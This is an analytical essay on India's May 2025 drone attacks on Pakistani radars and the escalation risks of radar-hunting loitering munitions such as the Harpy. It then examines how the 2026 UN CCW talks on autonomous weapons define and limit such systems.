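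Both governments agree that India sent drones on 8 May and that a military site at or near Lahore was damaged. The Indian Press Information Bureau's official statement, *Pakistan’s Bid to Escalate Negated* (2025), said that Indian forces had targeted radars and other air defence systems, and that India had "reliably learnt" that a system at Lahore was out of action. Overt Defense's *Pakistan Claims Shootdowns Of 25 Indian Drones* (2025) reported the Pakistani version, in which a Harop caused "partial" damage and injured four soldiers. Pakistan's account fits India's claim but does not confirm it, because the damaged equipment may not have been a radar or may still have worked.

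Pakistan's count of Indian drones shot down rose quickly, from 12 (The Standard) to 25 (Dawn's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan*) to 29 (The Express Tribune's *Pakistan downs 29 Israeli-made Harop drones used by India*, 2025), and reached 77 by midday on 9 May. Pakistan recovered some wreckage, and its military spokesman showed pictures of parts marked "Israel", according to The Media Line's *Pakistan Accuses India of Drone Strikes Using Israeli Technology, Urges International Response*. But nobody outside Pakistan has verified the totals, and some of the "Harops" may have been decoys, because India also seems to have flown British-made Banshee target drones.

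Satellite images are little help in checking the claims about radars, because a drone's warhead is much smaller than a cruise missile's and may leave no damage that a satellite can see. India could have disabled several radars or almost none.

### What is unknown about the operators

No public account explains how Indian crews chose and attacked individual radars. The official Indian statement does not name the weapon. The Express Tribune called the drones "remotely-piloted", but it may have used the term loosely. A Harop normally has an operator, but sources disagree about whether it can also attack radars without one.

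Pakistan says it brought down some of the drones by electronic means. If that is true, those drones relied on an outside signal, which could have been the operator's link or satellite navigation. The phrase "reliably learnt" might mean that no operator saw the Lahore strike, or that India had video of it and did not want to describe it.

The reports of Harpys, which come from the Indian press, matter more for the question of human control because a Harpy would probably have searched for its target without an operator. The debris is consistent with both the Harpy and the Harop, which was developed from it, so fragments may not show which drone fell. Even confirmation that a Harpy was used would not show how large an area it searched, what was in its target library, or whether it found a radar.

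The evidence about decisions at a higher level is slightly better. The Stimson Center reports that Indian commanders spoke of an "escalation control mechanism" that coordinated the three services' attacks. Senior officers therefore probably decided what kinds of target to attack and where, even if a drone chose the particular radar.

### Why attacking a radar can make a crisis worse

Losing a radar shortens a defender's warning. Suppose a border radar has a range of 200 kilometres and an airbase lies 150 kilometres behind it. A jet flying high at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres a minute, so the base gets about 23 minutes' warning. If the attacker destroys the border radar and the base has only its own radar, with the same range, the warning falls to about 13 minutes. For a missile four times as fast, it falls from about six minutes to just over three.

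The defender also has to guess what the attacker will do next. An air force that plans a long bombing campaign will usually attack radars first, but so may one that only wants to make a point. Suppose that Pakistani leaders thought there was a 10% chance that India was planning a major campaign. Suppose also that India would attack radars 90% of the time before such a campaign, and 20% of the time if it wanted only a limited exchange. After a radar attack, the chance of a major campaign would be:

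(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 33%

These numbers are invented, but any similar set leads to the same conclusion. A radar attack should make the defender more afraid even if the attacker plans to go no further. Public reassurance can do little to reduce that fear. India called its attack a response "in the same domain with same intensity", but a government preparing a surprise campaign might have said the same.

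Pakistani observers had further reasons to doubt it. Their government denied having attacked India the night before, so the drones looked like a new attack rather than a reply. Even observers who believed India's account could object that it had attacked targets in Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's two largest cities, while the places attacked in India were mostly much smaller.

The later fighting also gave some support to the fear of a larger attack. The Stimson Center thinks that the drone attacks of 8 and 9 May may have weakened Pakistan's defences before India's missile strikes on 10 May. The drones may have damaged equipment, and may also have led crews to switch their radars on less often. Tacit Rainbow's designers had hoped to make Soviet radar crews do the same. India may not have planned the missile strikes when it sent the first drones, but it still benefited from the drone attacks.

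The loss of each radar would do Pakistan limited immediate harm but make Indian aircraft safer in any later round, so India's attack also carried a threat, which India may have wanted Pakistan to notice. Such a threat can persuade an opponent to stop, or to use its missiles while its defences still work.

### When a radar may also warn of nuclear attack

These dangers are greater if the attacker hits something the defender needs for nuclear war. Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, warned that a major conventional war between the superpowers could put leaders under pressure to make decisions they had never intended. His example was fighting on NATO's northern flank, near important Soviet naval bases.

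Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but fails to see that its opponent will regard the act as crossing an important line. Accidental escalation begins with something nobody intended, such as a technical failure. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, points out that threats cannot deter either kind, because nobody has decided to escalate. Better understanding of the other side's limits may prevent inadvertent escalation, and more reliable equipment may prevent accidental escalation.

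Acton (2018) applied the idea to "entanglement", in which the same satellites, radars or communications serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker might destroy a warning radar only to help its aircraft get through, but the defender might see the attack as a sign of a coming nuclear strike. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". Acton also describes a "damage-limitation window", in which a state that hopes to limit a nuclear attack, for example by destroying enemy missiles before launch, may act early because it fears losing the systems it needs to do so.

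Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) judged that ground-based warning radars were vulnerable to precise conventional weapons. The Atlantic Council (2021) warns of a further danger, that a defender may not know whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear or conventional warhead. The two problems could reinforce each other, because a defender with fewer working radars would know less about where the missile came from and where it was going.

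Most of this work concerns the United States, Russia and China. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* found that all three had come to rely more on command systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces, and that their doctrines call for attacking such systems in a conventional war. It is not publicly known whether any radar India attacked had a role in Pakistan's nuclear warning. The Lahore system may have only defended the city. Acton worried mainly about systems in space or far from the fighting, but little of Pakistan was far from the fighting in May 2025, since India struck close to both the border and the capital.

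Posen's argument fits this case less well, because he was writing about a major war in which large forces threatened each other. India and Pakistan fought for four days and sent neither large ground forces across the border nor crewed aircraft into each other's airspace. Pressures that might build over weeks of heavy losses had little time to develop.

### What an unsupervised weapon adds

A radar-hunting drone has no information about who uses a radar's data. Specialists could leave a known nuclear warning radar out of its target library, but if one model of radar serves both air defence and nuclear warning, the signal is the same, and governments have good reason to keep such arrangements secret. An operator watching the radar on video could not tell the difference either. If planners choose a particular radar in advance, they can ask intelligence officers about it and leave it alone if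 they are unsure. With a drone that searches a wide area, they would have to ask about every radar it might find.

A Harpy that nobody can recall could also still be flying when a ceasefire begins. On 10 May the two armies agreed at about 3.30 p.m. Indian time to stop fighting at 5 p.m. A Harpy launched at 3 p.m. with 2.7 hours of endurance could have kept searching until about 5.40 p.m., and one with nine hours of endurance until midnight. There is no evidence that India had such drones in the air that afternoon. Commanders could avoid the problem by programming shorter flights, if they thought of it before launch. They could also set the ceasefire for after the last drone would have come down, but they would have to admit during the talks that they could not stop an attack already under way.

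An attack after a ceasefire would probably look deliberate. India accidentally launched a cruise missile in 2022, and McClafferty warns that a similar accident in May 2025 could have prompted immediate retaliation. A drone strike on the wrong radar would also raise suspicion of a deliberate attack, and the side that launched the drone might not know for hours what it had hit.

Scharre sees the most serious danger in armed drones that can patrol and return. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to destroy something, so it cannot be sent on patrol. A reusable drone could fly along a border during a crisis with permission to attack radars that seemed threatening. If it fired, it would in effect start the fighting without any leader having decided to begin a war. This would be true even if the drone had recognised the radar correctly and the radar would be a lawful target in wartime.

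If both sides had such machines, the machines could react to each other before anyone understood what was happening. Scharre compares this with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the main American share index lost nearly 10% within minutes. According to the first official report, one automated program took 20 minutes to complete a sale that would normally take hours, and other firms' trading programs reacted to it. Later investigators disputed this and charged a trader in London with manipulating the market. In most explanations, automated trading still helped make the fall worse.

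Trading firms do not show competitors their programs, so nobody can test in advance how all of them will behave together. Armed forces are even more secretive, and they also have an incentive to trick the enemy's machines, for instance by sending a decoy that makes a radar switch on. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre points out that no outside authority can halt the fighting in a war that way.

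A decoy crossing a border could cause an air defence system to turn on its radar automatically. A patrolling drone could then attack the radar, and the battery's automatic defences could fire at a nearby aircraft. If each response took two minutes, the sequence would be over in well under ten minutes, possibly before leaders received the first report. The danger is smaller with Harpys alone, because a person must decide on each launch.

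A person with time to think can sometimes interrupt such a sequence. Scharre's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system indicated five American nuclear missiles. Petrov thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with only five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, because the system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Soviet leaders could have telephoned Washington, but an American denial would have been weak evidence, because a real attacker would have denied it too.

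### Drones as a way to hold back

Drones may also help leaders limit a crisis. When a drone is shot down, no pilot dies or is captured, so the government that sent it is under less pressure to retaliate. A government that wants to respond can also send a drone with a small warhead instead of ordering a bombing raid.

Some of what happened in May 2025 supports this argument. After the apparent losses of 7 May, India could attack air defences without putting more pilots at risk. Pakistan's military reported four injured soldiers and one dead civilian from the drone attacks of 8 May, compared with the 40 civilian deaths it had reported from India's first strikes. Shooting down drones also gave Pakistan something to celebrate. Its information minister, quoted in the Express Tribune, called the wrecks "war trophies which will be kept in museums".

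But the same low cost may have made it easier for India to decide to attack. India avoided Pakistan's air defences on 7 May, when attacking them seemed too provocative, but attacked them with drones a day later. India's explanation is that Pakistan had attacked its military bases in the meantime. Both the weapons and the circumstances changed within about a day, so it is unclear from the timing which mattered more.

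The Stimson Center reports that some members of Pakistan's elite complained privately on 8 May that their government should have hit back sooner. On 9 May, Pakistan's military spokesman said that India "should take a hit" for the damage it had done. The Indian drones killed few people and may have delayed a larger Pakistani reply, but did not prevent one.

### What drove the escalation in May 2025

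Human decisions set the pace of escalation. India's drones attacked radars several hours after the Pakistani attack that India reported, and the missile strikes on airbases came nearly two days later. Officials gave briefings between rounds of attacks and spoke to foreign governments. Air defences may have reacted automatically within each attack, but there is no sign that a machine's response forced the next political decision.

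McClafferty reaches a similar conclusion from 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former military personnel. She found that both sides mostly escalated on purpose, because each believed it could control how far the fighting went. That belief encouraged them to take greater risks with conventional weapons. Her interviewees were looking back on a crisis that had ended without disaster, which may have made it seem more controllable than it was.

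McClafferty thinks the greatest risk of inadvertent escalation came from India's missile strike on the Nur Khan airbase, not from the drones. The base lies just over a mile from the organisation that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons, according to BusinessWorld, so Pakistani leaders could have feared an attempt to destroy their nuclear command. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India had not meant to strike nuclear facilities, though one called the location a kind of message that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the attack "left us with no option but to retaliate".

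A conventional attack came near something important to nuclear war and the defender could not be sure why, which is close to what Posen and Acton feared. But India chose the airbase deliberately, so an operator able to call off the missile would have had no reason to. Human control over each weapon does not prevent leaders from choosing a target that frightens their opponent more than they expect.

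The nuclear danger is hard to judge. On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that oversees its nuclear weapons, and a few hours later the defence minister said none was planned. The Stimson Center found less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between the two countries.

American officials were already alarmed before the strike on Nur Khan. Vice President JD Vance called India's prime minister on the evening of 9 May, Indian time, after the United States received worrying intelligence. India had attacked radars twice by then, which may have contributed to the alarm, but no official has said so, and the known reports give other explanations. According to one, the United States believed India had launched a cruise missile. The Stimson Center suggests that the United States may instead have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing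 the readiness of its nuclear weapons.

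## The United Nations text of 2026 and limits on targets

No treaty deals specifically with weapons like the Harpy. On 4 September 2026 an expert group under the CCW adopted a report whose definition of autonomous weapons covers the Harpy. An earlier draft would have restricted such weapons to "military objects", a category that includes the radars the Harpy attacks. The group dropped that restriction in July and apparently never restored it. In November the CCW's members agreed to work for two more years on an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

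The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had the task of agreeing on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the result could become a treaty or remain voluntary. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript made by speech recognition. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. The group worked by consensus, so any of the CCW's 128 members could block a sentence.

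### Whether the definition covers the Harpy

The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". The Harpy therefore counts, because people set its parameters but the drone finds the individual radar. Without the clause on parameters, a government could have argued that whoever wrote its radar library had already selected the targets.

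By June 2026 the draft also excluded weapons that attack a target people have already picked, which would presumably exclude a HARM fired at a chosen radar. The exclusion also covered a group of targets, which In den Bosch suggested changing to a "specific group of targets". In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final session, Bangladesh objected that a machine might then choose individual targets within a broad category. It preferred "a group of specific targets", meaning that people had determined each one. Under In den Bosch's wording, an owner of Harpys might have claimed that all of an enemy's air defence radars were one specific group.

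In den Bosch kept his wording but put an interpretation on the record on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Under this interpretation, a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation, and the exclusion does not apply if the weapon itself selects what to attack within a class of targets. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction. Nobody objected when he read out the interpretation, and Colombia later asked for future talks to build on it. But it is only the chair's interpretation, and later negotiators could disregard it.

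Ireland raised the separate problem that the exclusion took no account of time or distance, even though an operator's knowledge of a chosen target goes out of date as the weapon travels and searches. The anti-ship Tomahawk might have fallen outside the rules under this exclusion, because its crew chose a particular warship before the missile began its wide search.

The definition also depends on what a weapon can do. In den Bosch recorded that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A drone with both operator-controlled and autonomous modes, as SIPRI says the Harpy NG has, would therefore seem to count even if its owner always used the operator-controlled mode. This makes the definition broader than the American approach, which considers how a weapon is intended to function. It would also prevent a government from excluding a weapon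 just by changing its doctrine.

The word "lethal" could have excluded the Harpy, which attacks equipment, but the December text covers a weapon even if it is used only to damage or destroy objects. South Korea, which owns Harpys, suggested adding lethal force to the main definition while leaving that rule in place. Ireland and New Zealand feared that this would narrow the definition. The interpretation given by in den Bosch keeps the broader reading, so an owner could not easily argue that a weapon aimed at antennas falls outside the rules.

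### What an exclusion could change

The December definition was provisional. It allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" in future, without naming any. The final report also allows for later changes.

Whether the text covered the Harpy would depend on which exclusion governments chose. An exclusion for air defences that protect ships and bases would exempt Patriot and Aegis but not the Harpy. An exclusion for weapons that do not use machine learning would probably exempt the Harpy, along with many other older weapons. A government might also argue that the group's mandate concerned "emerging technologies" and that a drone first tested in 1989 is not one. No one is known to have proposed either exclusion or made this argument. But all five countries known to own the Harpy took part in the talks, and under the consensus rule any of them could make an exclusion a condition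 of its agreement.

Exempting a simple and predictable weapon would make some sense. But the rules would then no longer apply to the weapon with the longest record of searching for targets without supervision, including any later version with a wider range of targets.

### How the proposed controls would apply

Meeting the definition does not make a weapon illegal. The December text would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it lists measures that states "should" take. The table applies the main measures to a Harpy with no data link.

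| Measure in the December text | Harpy with no data link |
|---|---|
| Limit the types of targets | Complies, through its target library |
| Limit duration and area | Complies if planners set both |
| Limit the number of engagements | One for each drone, but a force can launch many |
| Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission | Complies, because it cannot rewrite its library |
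| Allow timely deactivation "and/or" provide self-destruction or something similar | Complies only if it destroys or disables itself |
| Stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects | Complies if the library is correct and the drone navigates accurately |

A Harpy could therefore satisfy the whole list, because the words "and/or" allow a drone that nobody can recall to comply as long as it eventually destroys itself.

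The text gives no numbers for its limits on area and duration, so two missions can both be limited in area and duration and still carry very different risks. At the illustrative rate used earlier for the Harpy, a drone meets an emitter it should not attack once every 50 hours. If planners cut the search area to a quarter and allow one hour, the chance of meeting at least one such emitter is 1 − e^(−0.005), or 0.5%. If they make the area four times as large and allow nine hours, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.72), or 51%.

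A limit on engagements matters more for weapons that can fire repeatedly, such as a Patriot battery or a reusable drone. By the last session, the draft no longer included this limit. According to a United Nations transcript from that week, the ICRC supported calls by Portugal, Ireland and Egypt to restore it.

The rule against a weapon changing its own mission is aimed at software that learns during use. If an enemy altered its radar signals, a drone with such software might add similar signals to its library without a specialist checking them. The drone might then find more enemy radars, but it might also add the signal of an airport radar.

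The report may not include that rule. On the afternoon of 4 September, Turkey was still explaining how it understood a paragraph about mission parameters. The following week, France listed subjects missing from the report, including limits on a weapon's changes to its own mission parameters. The group may have cut the rule in the final hours, when a few delegations brought last-minute changes, as Austria complained.

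### The limit on targets

The most important measure for radar-hunting weapons was the restriction of targets to "military objects". The phrase could mean any military objective, which would include a bus carrying soldiers and add little to existing law. The ICRC reads it more narrowly, as equipment that is military by nature, such as a radar. On either reading, "objects" seems to exclude people as targets, which would have been a large change for makers of small loitering munitions.

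| Date | Document or event | Restriction on targets |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | Rolling text | Present, according to the ICRC |
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | "Military objects" |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report | Dropped |
| August 2026 | ICRC working paper | Asks for "military objectives by nature" |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft report | No sign that it was restored |
| 4 September 2026 | Final report | Apparently absent |

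In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC argued that removing the restriction significantly weakened the text. It proposed a new clause limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

The ICRC also proposed a ban on weapons that people trigger by their presence or that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It added that police forces and armed groups might acquire such weapons. The Harpy would be lawful under both proposals if it attacked only military radars and its users obeyed the other rules.

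The ICRC repeated its request during the final session, but there is no sign that it succeeded. Another United Nations transcript shows that In den Bosch did not mention the restriction when he went through the main changes in the revised draft on 3 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not list the restriction among the final report's strengths either.

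A weaker limit probably remains. In den Bosch said he had brought part of the list of measures close to the language of the group's 2023 report. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* summarises that language as a call for states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. An army that programmed a drone to attack only pick-up trucks would comply, although many pick-ups are civilian.

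Armies have an understandable reason to resist the ICRC's stricter rule. A guerrilla force may own few objects that are military by nature and may fight from ordinary trucks and houses, so the rule would make autonomous weapons nearly useless against it. But a machine is also most likely to hit civilians in those conditions, so the rule would prevent the use of these weapons where its supporters think they are most dangerous.

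### Whether a commander can judge every strike in advance

The restriction also bears on a legal dispute about when the attacker must check the target. The ICRC says that the user must be satisfied, when activating the weapon, that every strike it might make would be lawful. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that users cannot do this with a weapon that selects its own target.

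Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks. The attacker must gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirm that the thing about to be hit is that target. With a Harpy, people settle the legal question in advance and leave the other three tasks to the drone. At launch there is no particular emitter to verify, so the person launching the drone cannot complete the verification. Sari concludes that if the law reserved every legal judgement to people before activation, nobody could use an autonomous weapon lawfully.

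He sees three possible solutions: the weapon can refer the decision back to a person, make the remaining legal judgements itself, or break off whenever an attack would require a judgement it cannot make. None of these would work for the original Harpy, which has no link to a person and can neither detect civilians nor weigh the harm to them.

Sari is right that launching a Harpy leaves some checking to the machine. But a commander may not need to know which radar the drone will attack if every radar it could attack is a lawful target with no civilians nearby. A commander can realistically judge that for a small area of desert over half an hour, but much less so for a city or a busy strait over nine hours. Each limit dropped from the text therefore makes the ICRC's position harder to defend.

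Restricting targets to military objectives by nature would not prevent misidentification. Sari points out that classing mobile rocket launchers as military does not establish whether a sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van. The restriction addresses objects whose status changes, such as the bus. Only a reliable sensor and a good target library can keep a weapon from mistaking a van for a launcher.

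### From "human control" to "control and human judgement"

At the session in March 2026, the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations rejected this phrase as too weak. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, connects the American refusal with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic a few weeks earlier. The connection is her interpretation, and she works for a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons.

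In September the group changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", so "human" no longer clearly describes the control. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls a force may need. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the paragraph still said that people exercise the control.

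The ICRC was less troubled by the change than its wider position might suggest. It told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, by anticipating and limiting them, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. A Harpy's crew could meet that standard in a well-chosen area.

Another proposal was that people should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". This would have been much harder for the Harpy to satisfy, because nobody could do it without a data link. Singapore called the idea impossible in practice and gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. The example suits Patriot better than the Harpy, whose search can last for hours. Italy later described the agreed form of control as "direct or indirect", which allows for limits that people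 set before launch.

Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the report further. The final version omits earlier references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Removing the reference to predictability matters less for the Harpy, which follows fixed rules, than for a drone that relies on an image classifier. A predictability requirement would have been one of the few parts of the text to favour the Harpy.

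Even so, Human Rights Watch and most supporters of a treaty thought the report a good enough basis for negotiations. (The official date of adoption is 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for missing a deadline.)

### What governments want

By the end of the session, 76 states had called for negotiations on a binding instrument, up from just over 40 at the start of March. Seventy of them were members of the CCW, which is a majority of its membership but not enough to adopt anything there. Austria said that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Brazil wanted a binding protocol, a new agreement attached to the CCW.

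Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It said autonomous weapons could aid compliance with the law and each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States praised the agreed definition but asked for more years of technical work and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. Such exchanges could be useful, since governments publish little about how they use these weapons, but they would not impose any limits.

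Some governments were more flexible about the legal form. France said a new mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards something everyone could accept. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining it with political commitments. Singapore said many saw a binding treaty as the gold standard, but warned that one without the main military powers would hardly be effective.

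The states that own the Harpy took different positions. Israel opposed binding rules. Turkey said that the group's work should not even serve as a step towards such rules, and that references to control created no new legal standard. India wanted more deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. China and South Korea said they hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. None is known to have defended the Harpy by name. The fixed limits in the draft would have required little change to the weapon.

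### The October vote and the November decision

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The resolution went further than one from 2025, in which the General Assembly had asked states only to work towards completing the elements, "with a view to future negotiations".

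The vote overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules within a short time, still far more than the number opposed.

Two proposals for negotiations were under consideration before the CCW's Review Conference met on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the talks.

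Early on 21 November, after a night of argument over a few words, the conference adopted something weaker. Members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding. Reuters reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, while the campaigner Beatrice Fihn said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road".

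The decision creates no new limits on the Harpy or any other autonomous weapon. Governments can propose the restriction on targets again, but the countries that opposed binding rules can still block it. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider talks outside the CCW, where a majority might be able to adopt a treaty. South Africa and South Korea had already warned against splitting the discussions. A treaty adopted outside the CCW would bind only the states that joined it, and Israel, which makes the Harpy, would probably stay out.
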